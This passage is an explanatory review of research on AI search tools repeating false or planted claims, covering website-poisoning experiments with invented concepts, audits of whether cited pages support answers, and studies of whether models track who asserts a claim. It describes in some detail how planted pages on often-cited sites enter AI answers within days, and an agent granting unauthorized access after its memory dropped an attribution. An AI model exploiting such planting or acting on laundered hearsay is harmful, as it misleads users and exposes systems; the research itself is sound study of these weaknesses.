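*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments, which covered ten AI search tools. The researchers first asked the tools 120 ordinary questions to find out which websites they cite. They then tried to open accounts and publish on 22 of those sites. On 15, a new user faced only low or medium barriers to doing both.

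In April 2026 they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics at each of nine publishing sites. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented technique that supposedly reduced bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity. The second was the existing debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic. The third was an invented ergonomic keyboard. Before publishing, they checked that the tools had no information on the invented names and figures.

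Every day for a week, they asked all ten tools the same questions. They counted how often an answer cited one of their articles and how often it contained a "marker", a name, phrase or number they had planted. Eight tools cited an article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol within the week, including all four that mainly search the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI, Grok and Perplexity. The table gives each tool's rates, counted from the first day it cited an article.

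| Tool | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Contained a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google's AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek | none | never | never |

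These percentages leave out the days before a tool found the articles, so they are higher than the rates for the whole week. Of the 1,004 answers across all three topics, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

Neither measure records whether an answer accepts or questions the planted claim. An answer reading "one unverified post claims a 94.7% reduction" would count as containing a planted detail, just like an answer that presented the figure as fact. Liu and colleagues say they measured neither accuracy nor persuasion. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers without repeating any planted details, so it may have linked to them while warning about them, or used them only for general background. The experiment shows that a planted page can enter an AI answer within days, but it doesn't show how often the tools presented the claim as true, which is the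 important question for restated errors.

The tools picked up the other two topics much less often. Only three of the ten cited the articles about programmers, and only three cited those about the keyboard. Even after a first citation, planted details appeared in just 3.5% of answers about programmers and 4.7% of those about keyboards. "Other topics mostly didn't land", Southern (2026) wrote in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, an article for the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

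That is true of those two topics, but Liu and colleagues also tested ten other inventions, including a late-night soymilk stall, a temporary bookstore and a photography project. Each got three posts, one on each of the three sites that had worked best before. Nine of the ten inventions appeared in at least one tool's answers within a week. Across all ten tools over the whole week, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a planted detail, so planting worked considerably better here than in the main experiment.

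They also bought the same service commercially. For $14, a Chinese marketing firm published 13 posts about an invented imaging technique on five websites, finishing 28 minutes after the payment. Within another hour, Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating planted details. A new page can therefore reach an AI answer in under 90 minutes, though one purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

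The planted articles differed from ordinary reporting in ways that probably raised the rates. ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers edited them, following a template with at least four subheadings, a section of questions and answers, and statistics or quotations to suggest authority. A local newspaper correcting a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to write that way. People also invented the falsehoods and chose them to be distinctive and harmless. A language model's own errors tend to be more ordinary, like a wrong birthday, and may be harder for another system to recognise as odd.

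### Questions that only one page answers

The planted falsehoods worked best in data voids, which are topics with almost nothing else on the web about them. Before Germain wrote his page, nobody had ranked journalists by their hot dog eating. Likewise, a planted page about a bookstore that doesn't exist has no good page to compete with. The invented statistic about the future of junior programmers, in contrast, had to compete with a great many articles.

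Competition probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The keyboard and the Cactus Gravity Protocol were both fictional, yet far fewer tools cited the articles about the keyboard. The questions about the protocol also started by asking for a definition, while those about the keyboard asked which product would suit a user and whether to buy it, and many real keyboards would suit that user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that subject, competition and type of question changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

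Osmanovic Thunström's conversations with chatbots show the effect of wording more directly. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue light. Someone who asked "What is bixonimania?" didn't need those steps, because the question implies that the disease is real and its unusual name matches only pages about the hoax. Reporters who have heard of a hoax will naturally use the name, so their results exaggerate the risk for a patient who knows only the symptoms. Her longer conversation shows that the risk for such a patient still isn't zero.

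Unusual wording can also protect against a hoax by leading search tools away from the false page. The only hoax that failed completely in the second round was about an "aroma storage box". Liu and colleagues checked the answers by hand and concluded that the tools had misread the name or rewritten it into a search for something else.

The website matters as well. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles with conflicting details about five little-visited travel destinations. They put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first visible result every time. The other sites needed at least 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week.

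Germain nevertheless succeeded with a single page on his own website, perhaps because it was the only page on its subject, while the travel destinations were real places with other pages about them. Search engines may also have found an established journalist's site more easily than a new one. The travel result is worrying for corrections, because someone defamed by a chatbot may have only a small personal website on which to publish a denial, while copies of the accusation may be on sites that the tools are more likely to use.

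Publishing more copies led to more citations, though not in proportion. One article on the Chinese site Sohu led to 24 citations across the ten tools, while 20 articles led to 128. Liu and colleagues used a different invented product for each number of articles, so differences between the products may explain part of the increase.

### After the hoaxes became public

Chatbots seem to have become less likely to describe bixonimania as real once newspapers started writing about it, the opposite of what should happen if press coverage feeds errors. NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, and several systems gave corrected answers after Nature's report.

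The coverage may explain why the tools described the disease as fictional. The story was that someone had invented the disease, so words like "fake" and "made up" appeared in headlines and throughout the articles. A passage taken from such an article has a good chance of including a statement that the disease isn't real. Several outlets also covered the story within a short time, so the tools had many pages to draw on that described the disease as fictional.

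But other things changed during the same weeks. Cureus had just retracted its article, and the preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report. The companies also knew about the problem by then and could have intervened. Since the chatbots had been changing their answers within days even before the report, a few better replies afterwards are weak evidence for any one cause. Separating the causes would require asking the same questions repeatedly before and after Nature's report. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a before-and-after test, described below with the audits.

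Some of the coverage also contains sentences that could mislead a search tool. Rachel Feltman opened Scientific American's podcast by asking whether listeners' eyes had ever felt sore after too much screen time. She then said, "You might have a condition known as bixonimania", before explaining that chatbots might have told them so. Her wording has the same weakness as the deadpan opening of the article about Trump and rabies, though there is no known case of a tool repeating what she said.

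An older hoax allows a rare comparison of several tools on the same false claim. "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars villain, comes from a parody of a scientific paper about mitochondria. The Decoder found that Google's AI Overview presented the syndrome as medical fact. Perplexity did not cite the paper and discussed the film character's psychology instead. ChatGPT's search answered that the syndrome appeared "in a satirical context within a parody article". It may have identified the parody from coverage of the hoax or from the jokes in the paper itself, but either way it mentioned the false claim without asserting it. The comparison used only one question per tool, so it does not establish a general difference between them.

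An AI search tool can keep using a false page for a short time after it has been deleted, when readers can no longer check it. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days and kept questioning the tools for four more days. The number of citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on each of those four days, presumably because it had stored copies or had not yet updated its index.

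Germain's and Liu's experiments provide even less evidence about the effect of exposure. Germain's BBC article was itself the exposure, so all the answers he described came before it. Liu and colleagues asked all ten tools about their topics again after cleaning up, and they added visible disclaimers to posts they could still edit. These steps could have directly tested whether a warning on a page changes the answer, but they did not publish the results.

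Their paper has since made another test possible. An appendix labels the concept as fabricated, then prints the original false claim, including the words "the Cactus Gravity Protocol (CGP) reduced fuel-tank cavitation by 94.7%". The planted articles are gone, so a tool that now gives the figure as fact and links to the paper would be using the exposure of the hoax as evidence for the false claim.

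## Audits of AI search tools in use

Audits of AI search tools measure whether the answer is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether a person or an AI wrote that page. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Bing produced a false accusation against Jonathan Turley and cited a column that denied it. Because a person wrote that column, an audit that only counted AI-written pages would have found nothing wrong.

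### Asking before and after a fact check

The best evidence on how a published correction changes AI answers comes from the charity Full Fact. In February 2026 its reporters began testing chatbots on the claims they were checking. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, then put it to three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 shortly before the article was published and again afterwards.

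Full Fact published its first five months of results in August 2026 and counted 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Each entry covers one claim, which several models often got wrong. The table splits the entries by model.

| Model | Claims it got wrong before the fact check | Claims it got wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
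| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so these figures are not error rates. It also doesn't say how many questions it asked a second time, so the drop from 33 entries to six doesn't show how often corrections worked.

Most of the claims concerned pictures or video. Three models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok and one Gemini model misidentified a Green Party campaign video in Bengali as an election celebration. In both cases, the models gave correct answers after the fact check. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real after Full Fact had published its article, while Grok and another Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to identify such images correctly.

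Full Fact describes no answer that cited one of its fact checks while repeating the falsehood, and every answer it describes as using its articles was correct. However, it doesn't list the sources of the wrong answers given after publication, so some of those sources could be pages that restated the claim. Five of these six answers repeated old errors. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor. This looks like a new hallucination, since a fact check about the mayor is unlikely to have denied that he held the office.

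The evidence that corrections help is stronger here than it was for bixonimania, because several of the improved answers cited the corrections. But there was no comparison group of claims that nobody corrected, and other outlets may have debunked some of the same pictures in the meantime. Full Fact's articles are also written to give a verdict on a claim, while a news story or personal column about a chatbot's mistake may deny the false claim less often and less plainly.

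OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method, which used the companies' APIs (channels that let software query a model directly) instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. This matters a good deal because 27 of the 33 earlier entries were about pictures or footage, and a model that can't open a post has to answer without seeing what it shows. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a new test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have handled the claims before corrections were available.

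An earlier Full Fact check, *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, had a worse result. In 2025, Full Fact staff searched with frames from misleading videos, and Google's AI Overviews gave some clips the same wrong location or date as the social media posts had. Full Fact had already debunked some of these claims, according to the version in The Northern Times. Google's systems may have missed the fact checks, or may have found them but left out their verdicts. Google's reply allowed for both explanations, as it mentioned features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

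Results like these depend heavily on which claims are tested. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on sensitive civic subjects, though some gave outdated figures or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. Subjects such as voter ID have had good official pages for years, whereas a claim that is only a few days old may have none. Both tests measure whether answers are true, so a restated error would count the same as any other mistake.

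### Who wrote the cited pages

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) examines how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. The researchers typed 712 questions about health, politics and the environment that people had put to AI systems into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154, and a detector called Pangram classed about 16% of those as AI-generated.

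Pangram is itself a neural network, trained on large amounts of human and machine text to tell the two apart. It can mislabel human text as machine-written, which raises the measured share, or miss machine-written text, which lowers it. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested for both errors. Pangram flagged none of the 200 texts that people wrote before 2022 and all 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models.

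Pangram did worse on real websites, missing about 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it misses the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%, not 16%. That correction is rough, because people may have written some of the 105 articles, and because a site that mass-produces news is a poor model for a health charity or a government agency. False positives are a smaller concern, because even a 1% rate, which a test of 200 texts could easily miss, would account for fewer than 200 of the 3,056 pages Pangram flagged.

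Pangram flagged 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's percentage is low partly because it cited about twice as many pages per answer as Gemini. The two had almost the same number of flagged pages, 765 for ChatGPT and 782 for Gemini.

A page written by an AI can be accurate. The flagged pages included some from a US government archive of medical papers and some from The Times of India. A scientist may have used a chatbot to polish the English of a sound paper, and Pangram cannot distinguish that from a chatbot inventing the results. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were true, and they note that AI-generated text isn't necessarily low quality. Their list also includes 28 pages from Factually, the website that denied a real shooting in Kyle Kingsbury's case, and would count a false page from the site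 the same as a correct one.

The measure also misses the pages that matter most for restated errors. People wrote Sean Endicott's article about Bard, Turley's column and Katie Notopoulos's account of eating pizza with glue, so an AI search tool that excluded every AI-written page would still have kept all three.

In September 2026, Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle. Plus de la moitié des sources citées par ChatGPT* (2026) gave a much higher figure, putting the AI-written share of sources cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at more than half. The French headline uses the conditional "seraient", a verb form French journalists use to report a claim without vouching for it. English has no such form, and a summary that translated it as "are" would state the claim as fact.

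AI-written pages that Pangram missed can't easily explain the gap between 16% and more than half on their own. Pangram would have to miss over two thirds of AI-written pages, more than twice the share it missed in the harder test. The pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't read don't explain the gap either, since the AI-written share would be only 39% even if an AI had written all of them.

The age of the cited pages could make a bigger difference. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports signs of AI writing in one in ten pages from a July 2026 sample of 10,000 web pages. Pew notes that many of these pages were too old for an AI to have written them. The share is far higher among new pages. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles and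 lists through three detectors and found that about half of new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025.

An audit that asks about this week's news or the best new headphones would therefore draw on a pool in which half the articles may be machine-written, while questions about vaccines or sea level lead to older pages. A study that counts every page with some AI editing will also find more AI pages than one that counts only pages an AI mostly wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out the 283 pages that Pangram labeled "possibly AI", though these would have added only 1.5 percentage points. Both reports covered ChatGPT and Gemini, but the other tools differed.

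Other evidence makes the higher figure harder to accept as a general rate. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, although they make up half of new articles. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on ranking in search engines, but Allaham and Diakopoulos's figure of 7.3% for ChatGPT is consistent with its finding. For typical questions about health, politics and the environment, 16% to 23% is the better supported estimate.

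### Whether the cited page supports the answer

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran an early test of links in AI answers, described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%.

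Of 200 answers from Grok 3, 154 cited a link that led to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. Several tools also linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original articles. A correction that the publisher adds to the original may never reach the copy.

All of these tools are now old, and the task was unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The test also ran each query only once. It measured whether a tool could find and link to the right page, which a reader needs in order to check the answer, but not whether the answer represented the article correctly.

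In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether the cited pages support what the overviews say. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into short factual claims. It then compared 98,020 claims with the text of the pages each overview cited and gave each claim one of five labels.

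| Label | Meaning | Example from the study | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited material conflicts | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
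| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, which Petrova (2026) reported as "one in nine" in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, written for the website PsyPost. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model's label was too favorable.

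The real rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read everything Google cited. They left out Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Google also gave current temperatures from a live feed, but the numbers on the cited forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved those pages. As a result, fewer than half the claims in the climate category counted as supported, compared with 94.8% in health.

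The study also suggests that citing better sources would not help much. Xu and colleagues scored the cited websites from 0 to 1, using credibility ratings from experts and the public. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results on the same page 0.65, so Google does seem to choose good sources. But credibility had almost no correlation with whether the sources supported the overview's claims (0.045, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). An overview that cited a respected newspaper was about as likely to contain an unsupported claim as one that cited an obscure blog. This fits the confirmed restated errors, where the cited articles were accurate.

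AI search answers can become more accurate even as the pages they link to confirm fewer of them. The New York Times had the AI company Oumi test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches, first with the Gemini 2 model and later with Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. The share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to confirm also rose, from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and confirmed therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Oumi used its own AI systems to judge the answers, and The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) notes that Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart.

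Much of the difference between Oumi's 56% and Xu and colleagues' 11% comes from the unit counted. Oumi counted answers, while Xu and colleagues counted claims. An AI Overview contains about 13 short claims on average, and one unsupported claim is enough for the whole answer to count as unsupported. In Xu and colleagues' study, 58% of the overviews had at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support. TechSpot's human-written summary also lost a qualification, giving Oumi's 56% as a share of all searches when it applied only to the correct answers.

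An answer can be false even when its sources support it. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. If those articles made the same claim, the answer would pass a test that checks only whether sources support it. Google's description of the oil storage company that ProPublica investigated would also pass.

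### How a restated error can pass

The simplest way to check whether a cited page supports an answer is to look for the answer's words on the page. This fails for the newspaper article about the town bridge. Suppose an AI search tool answers "The town bridge is closed for repairs until March" and cites the article. All nine words appear there in the same order, so the error scores 100%. A second tool answers, correctly, "A chatbot falsely told drivers that the bridge was closed." This answer scores only 70%, because the article doesn't contain three of its ten words ("falsely", "told" and "was").

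A checker has to read the surrounding text to see that the newspaper rejects the claim, as the formal definition of an attributable statement, covered in the next section, requires. The model that Xu and colleagues used as a checker received long stretches of text, so it should do much better than a count of shared words. In the bridge example, it could use the council's denial to label the claim Incorrect. But it could also mislabel the claim Clear, because the rule for that label required literal support and the article contains the chatbot's sentence word for word. The headline with the word "wrongly" may also have been missing, since the software that prepared the pages kept the main body of each article and removed page headers, which may sometimes have included the headline.

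The audit also can't show how often Google keeps an attribution that a reader needs. When the model split an overview into claims, each claim had to be about the world and not about the source. If an overview included "according to the company", the model could drop those words, or the whole claim, before the check began.

In one audit, in 2026, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam of the Australian ADM+S Centre examined the stance AI Overviews take toward conspiracy theories. One theory holds that "15-minute cities", a planning idea that puts shops and schools within walking distance, are a scheme to control people. Of the overviews on this topic, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Because these overviews don't assert the theory, a test that only marks answers true or false could pass them. The researchers marked the stance of the answer,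 though, and identifying a restated error requires comparing that stance with the cited page's.

None of these audits measured how often restated errors occur. Full Fact came closest, because it asked about claims with a known correction online, but its results don't show which page each wrong answer came from. In Xu and colleagues' study, restated errors could be among the 2,609 claims labelled Incorrect, the 1,367 labelled Ambiguous, or the nearly 83,000 labelled Clear.

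Their data could partly answer this question. The checking model had to name the passage behind each verdict, so a researcher could search the Incorrect and Ambiguous claims for those that the cited page attributes to someone else and rejects. To identify restated AI errors, the researcher would then have to find which of those claims an AI system had made first. The count would still miss any restated errors rated Clear, and trending searches, half of which are about sport, seldom concern a chatbot's error.

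## Can language models tell a report from an assertion?

When an AI search tool repeats an error, the model may have misread the correction, or it may have understood it and then left out the attribution. Laboratory tests can separate these two failures. When asked directly, models are fairly good at identifying whose claim a sentence contains and whether the writer agrees with it, but they often lose this information when they summarise.

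### Who holds a claim, and how firmly

A simple record of who claims what in a text lists a holder, a claim and a firmness in each entry. The holder is the person, publication or system that the text presents as making the claim, so a chatbot can be a holder without believing anything. Firmness ranges from certainty that the claim is true, through degrees of doubt, to certainty that it is false. If the text gives no sign either way, the firmness is recorded as "not stated".

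The sentence "The Verge said Bing wrongly told users that Bard was closed" contains claims from three sources: its writer, The Verge and Bing.

| Holder | Firmness | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | Certain it is true | The Verge said that Bing wrongly told users Bard was closed |
| The Verge | Certain it is true | Bing told users that Bard was closed |
| The Verge | Certain it is false | Bard was closed |
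| Bing | Certain it is true | Bard was closed |
| The writer | Not stated | Bard was closed |

The third entry comes from the word "wrongly". That word could also be the writer's own comment, in which case the last entry would change to "certain it is false". Either way, the text contains the claim "Bard was closed", but only Bing asserts it. An answer that reads "Bard is closed" keeps the claim and the firmness from Bing's entry but omits Bing as the holder.

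A summary can usually drop an attribution if nobody disputes the claim, but it has to keep the attribution if the text rejects the claim. For example, "The Verge said Bing wrongly told users that Bard was closed" can be shortened to "Bing wrongly told users that Bard was closed", which is still true. Removing "Bing wrongly told users that" instead leaves "The Verge said Bard was closed", which is false. A model therefore has to detect whether the text rejects a claim, as well as whether it attributes the claim to someone.

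### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could make this distinction in counterspeech, replies that repeat a hateful or false statement to reject it. One reply in the data begins, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." An article correcting a chatbot has much the same structure.

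They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 false statements from social media, along with replies rejecting them, and asked whether each text used or mentioned the false claim. GPT-4 wrongly classed 23.4% of the replies as uses. One version of GPT-3.5 did so for only 8.1%, but it also classed about half of the false statements as mentions, so its low error rate on replies came largely from the fact that it tended to answer "mention".

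GPT-4 did better on the more practical question of whether a text was misinformation, but it still wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies. Across misinformation and hate speech, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had also got the use and mention question wrong, compared with 4.5% of those for which it had got that question right.

Models made fewer mistakes on replies that contained forceful words such as "fake" and "lying". The milder "wrong" was more common among the replies GPT-4 misclassified, but many of those were also about vaccines, and the subject may have caused the errors. Errors were more common on replies with quotation marks, even though these ought to make a mention easier to spot. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies that contained them and 9.8% of the rest. Probably only about 20 replies had quotation marks, since all three models' error rates for them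 are multiples of 5%.

GPT-4 did better when the prompt explained the distinction. Gligorić and colleagues added a definition and worked examples, and told the model to consider whether the text used or mentioned the claim before giving a verdict. The share of replies it flagged as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, while the share of real misinformation it caught fell only from 92.0% to 89.6%.

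These models are several generations old and only had to label short posts, so their error rates are weak evidence about current search tools. The experiment is still useful because it showed a model treating a rejection of a claim as an instance of the claim, and linked that mistake to the model's failure to separate use from mention.

### Whose belief a text expresses

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked models directly about beliefs. In one task, they told the model that a named person believes something and asked whether that person believes it. In another, the user states a belief, starting with "I believe that", and asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes in both tasks, even if the belief is false.

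The models in this first version, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, correctly answered 80.7% of the questions about other people's beliefs and 54.4% of those about the user's own. The published study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that newer models scored 95% on other people's false beliefs and 62.6% on the user's.

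When models made mistakes about the user's beliefs, they typically corrected the fact instead of acknowledging the belief. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models' accuracy dropped by 34.3% when a belief stated with "I believe that" was false instead of true, but by only 1.6% with "Mary believes that".

The second form is closer to "the chatbot said that", so the higher scores are the relevant ones for restated errors. They suggest that a model can attribute a false claim to the person who holds it when the sentence names that person and the question asks about them. The models could also recognise many of these statements as false from their training, which would not help with a new accusation against a little-known professor.

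A much harder test uses FactBank, a collection of news text in which linguists marked who is committed to each claim. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the task with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." Trurit is committed to the claim that it is phasing out the routers. The writer is committed only to Trurit having said so, and doesn't state a view on whether it is true. A model has to find the events in a sentence, identify who holds a belief about each one, and judge how firmly they hold it.

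Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models without giving them worked examples. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's entries that were right (precision) with the share of the correct entries it found (recall). The best F1 was 78.9% for the writer's own commitments and 25.3%, from DeepSeek R1, for the commitments of others mentioned in the text. Models therefore appear to do very poorly at the second task, which is the one a correction requires.

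But an entry counts as correct only if all three parts match the linguists' version, and FactBank has unusual conventions. It records the holder in the example as "Inc.", so the researchers had to use another model to convert names into that form. They also classified 326 errors that R1 made on holders within the text. Of these, 150 were disagreements about which words count as events, such as whether "construction" is one, and 53 involved the wrong firmness.

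The remaining 123 errors involved the wrong holder. Often R1 named the writer as the holder instead of the person quoted, which is the same mistake as reading a report as an assertion. Others involved pronouns such as "it", and Murzaku and Rambow do not count the two kinds separately. The 25.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often models misunderstand a quoted claim, but the error analysis confirms that even a model that reasons step by step sometimes attributes a quoted claim to the writer.

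*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) removes most of these complications by using artificial chains. A witness reports a fact to a second person, who passes it on to a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model has to say who saw the event, who heard about it from the witness and who heard about it only from someone else. Twelve models received the chain both as ordinary sentences in shuffled order and as an explicit list of who told whom.

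Four models made no mistakes in either version, and a fifth made one. Five others treated some relayed reports as if they came straight from the witness. GPT-4o-mini did this for 41 of 60 relayed reports, even with the explicit list. GPT-4o made no mistakes with the sentences but got only a quarter of the sixth-step reports right when the same information came as a list. Some models can therefore recognize relayed reports well, but accuracy varies greatly between models and can depend on the format of the text.

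A model can also notice that something is a report and still give it almost as much weight as a fact. Jhang (*Hearsay or Fact?*, 2026) measured this by asking models how likely a statement was before and after they received one more sentence. For instance, a model might conclude from wet ground and open umbrellas that it has rained, then learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new sentence either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

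The new information moved the estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the model. In 13 of 15 model set-ups, adding "Someone said that" reduced the movement, but only by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In some set-ups, it also made estimates more likely to move the wrong way. The set-ups included versions of recent models such as GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

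Nobody knows what the right reduction would be, because the data contain no human estimates for comparison, and believing most of what people say is often sensible. Jhang's reports also came without any denial. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that attribution alone protects a reader. If an article quotes a chatbot's claim without comment, a model may treat the quotation as fairly good evidence for the claim.

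### Losing a warning between reading and writing

*LaunderBench* also tests what models do with a warning when they write an ordinary answer. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 sets of five web pages about invented places, people and things, so no model could already know the answer. In each set, every page repeats a claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The benchmark measures whether the model's answer presents the claim as established.

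In one version, a page includes an editor's note saying that the figure is unverified and comes from a single unsupported source. With the note, the twelve models presented the claim as established in 0% to 4% of cases. Without it, the rates ranged from 0% to 96% because some models treated repetition as confirmation, which is a separate problem about counting sources. Adding the note cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 96% to 4%.

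This suggests that even weak models follow a plain warning in the text they receive. That is encouraging for corrections, especially as the note only called the claim unverified and did not deny it. The result also makes it somewhat more likely that Bing's model never received Sean Endicott's denials, although the model Bing used in 2023 was older than any of these and may have been worse at following such warnings.

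The warning can still disappear when one model writes a summary and another answers from it, even if the first model recognised the problem. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about 100 weakly sourced claims, it correctly identified 97 as weak. They then gave the next step only GPT-4o's written summary, and 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a label cut this to three.

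Many AI search tools now work in several steps, and a step that writes notes for the next one could lose a correction in the same way. GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never presented a weak claim as established in the simpler test, where the answering model had all five pages, even without the editor's note. That result shows careful reading, but the test didn't measure whether these models' summaries would keep the details that mark a claim as weak.

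### What happens to hearsay in an agent's memory

The most detailed work on preservation concerns the memory of AI agents. An agent that works over many days can't reread every conversation, so a language model summarizes each one in short notes that the agent consults later. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a person tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory records that Alice "was elevated to administrator status", and a later step gives her access to systems she has no right to use. Kwon calls this "factwashing", a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes who said it, how sure they were or when it held.

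*FACTWASH*, published in August 2026, describes a program that compares a note with its source and flags such losses. Kwon wanted to know when a word list is enough to detect them and when a language model is necessary. The evaluation used 105,596 sentences in which other researchers had marked negation, hedging or attribution. The sentences marked for attribution, about 47,700 in all, came from political news. Kwon tuned the word lists on some of the documents and tested them on the rest.

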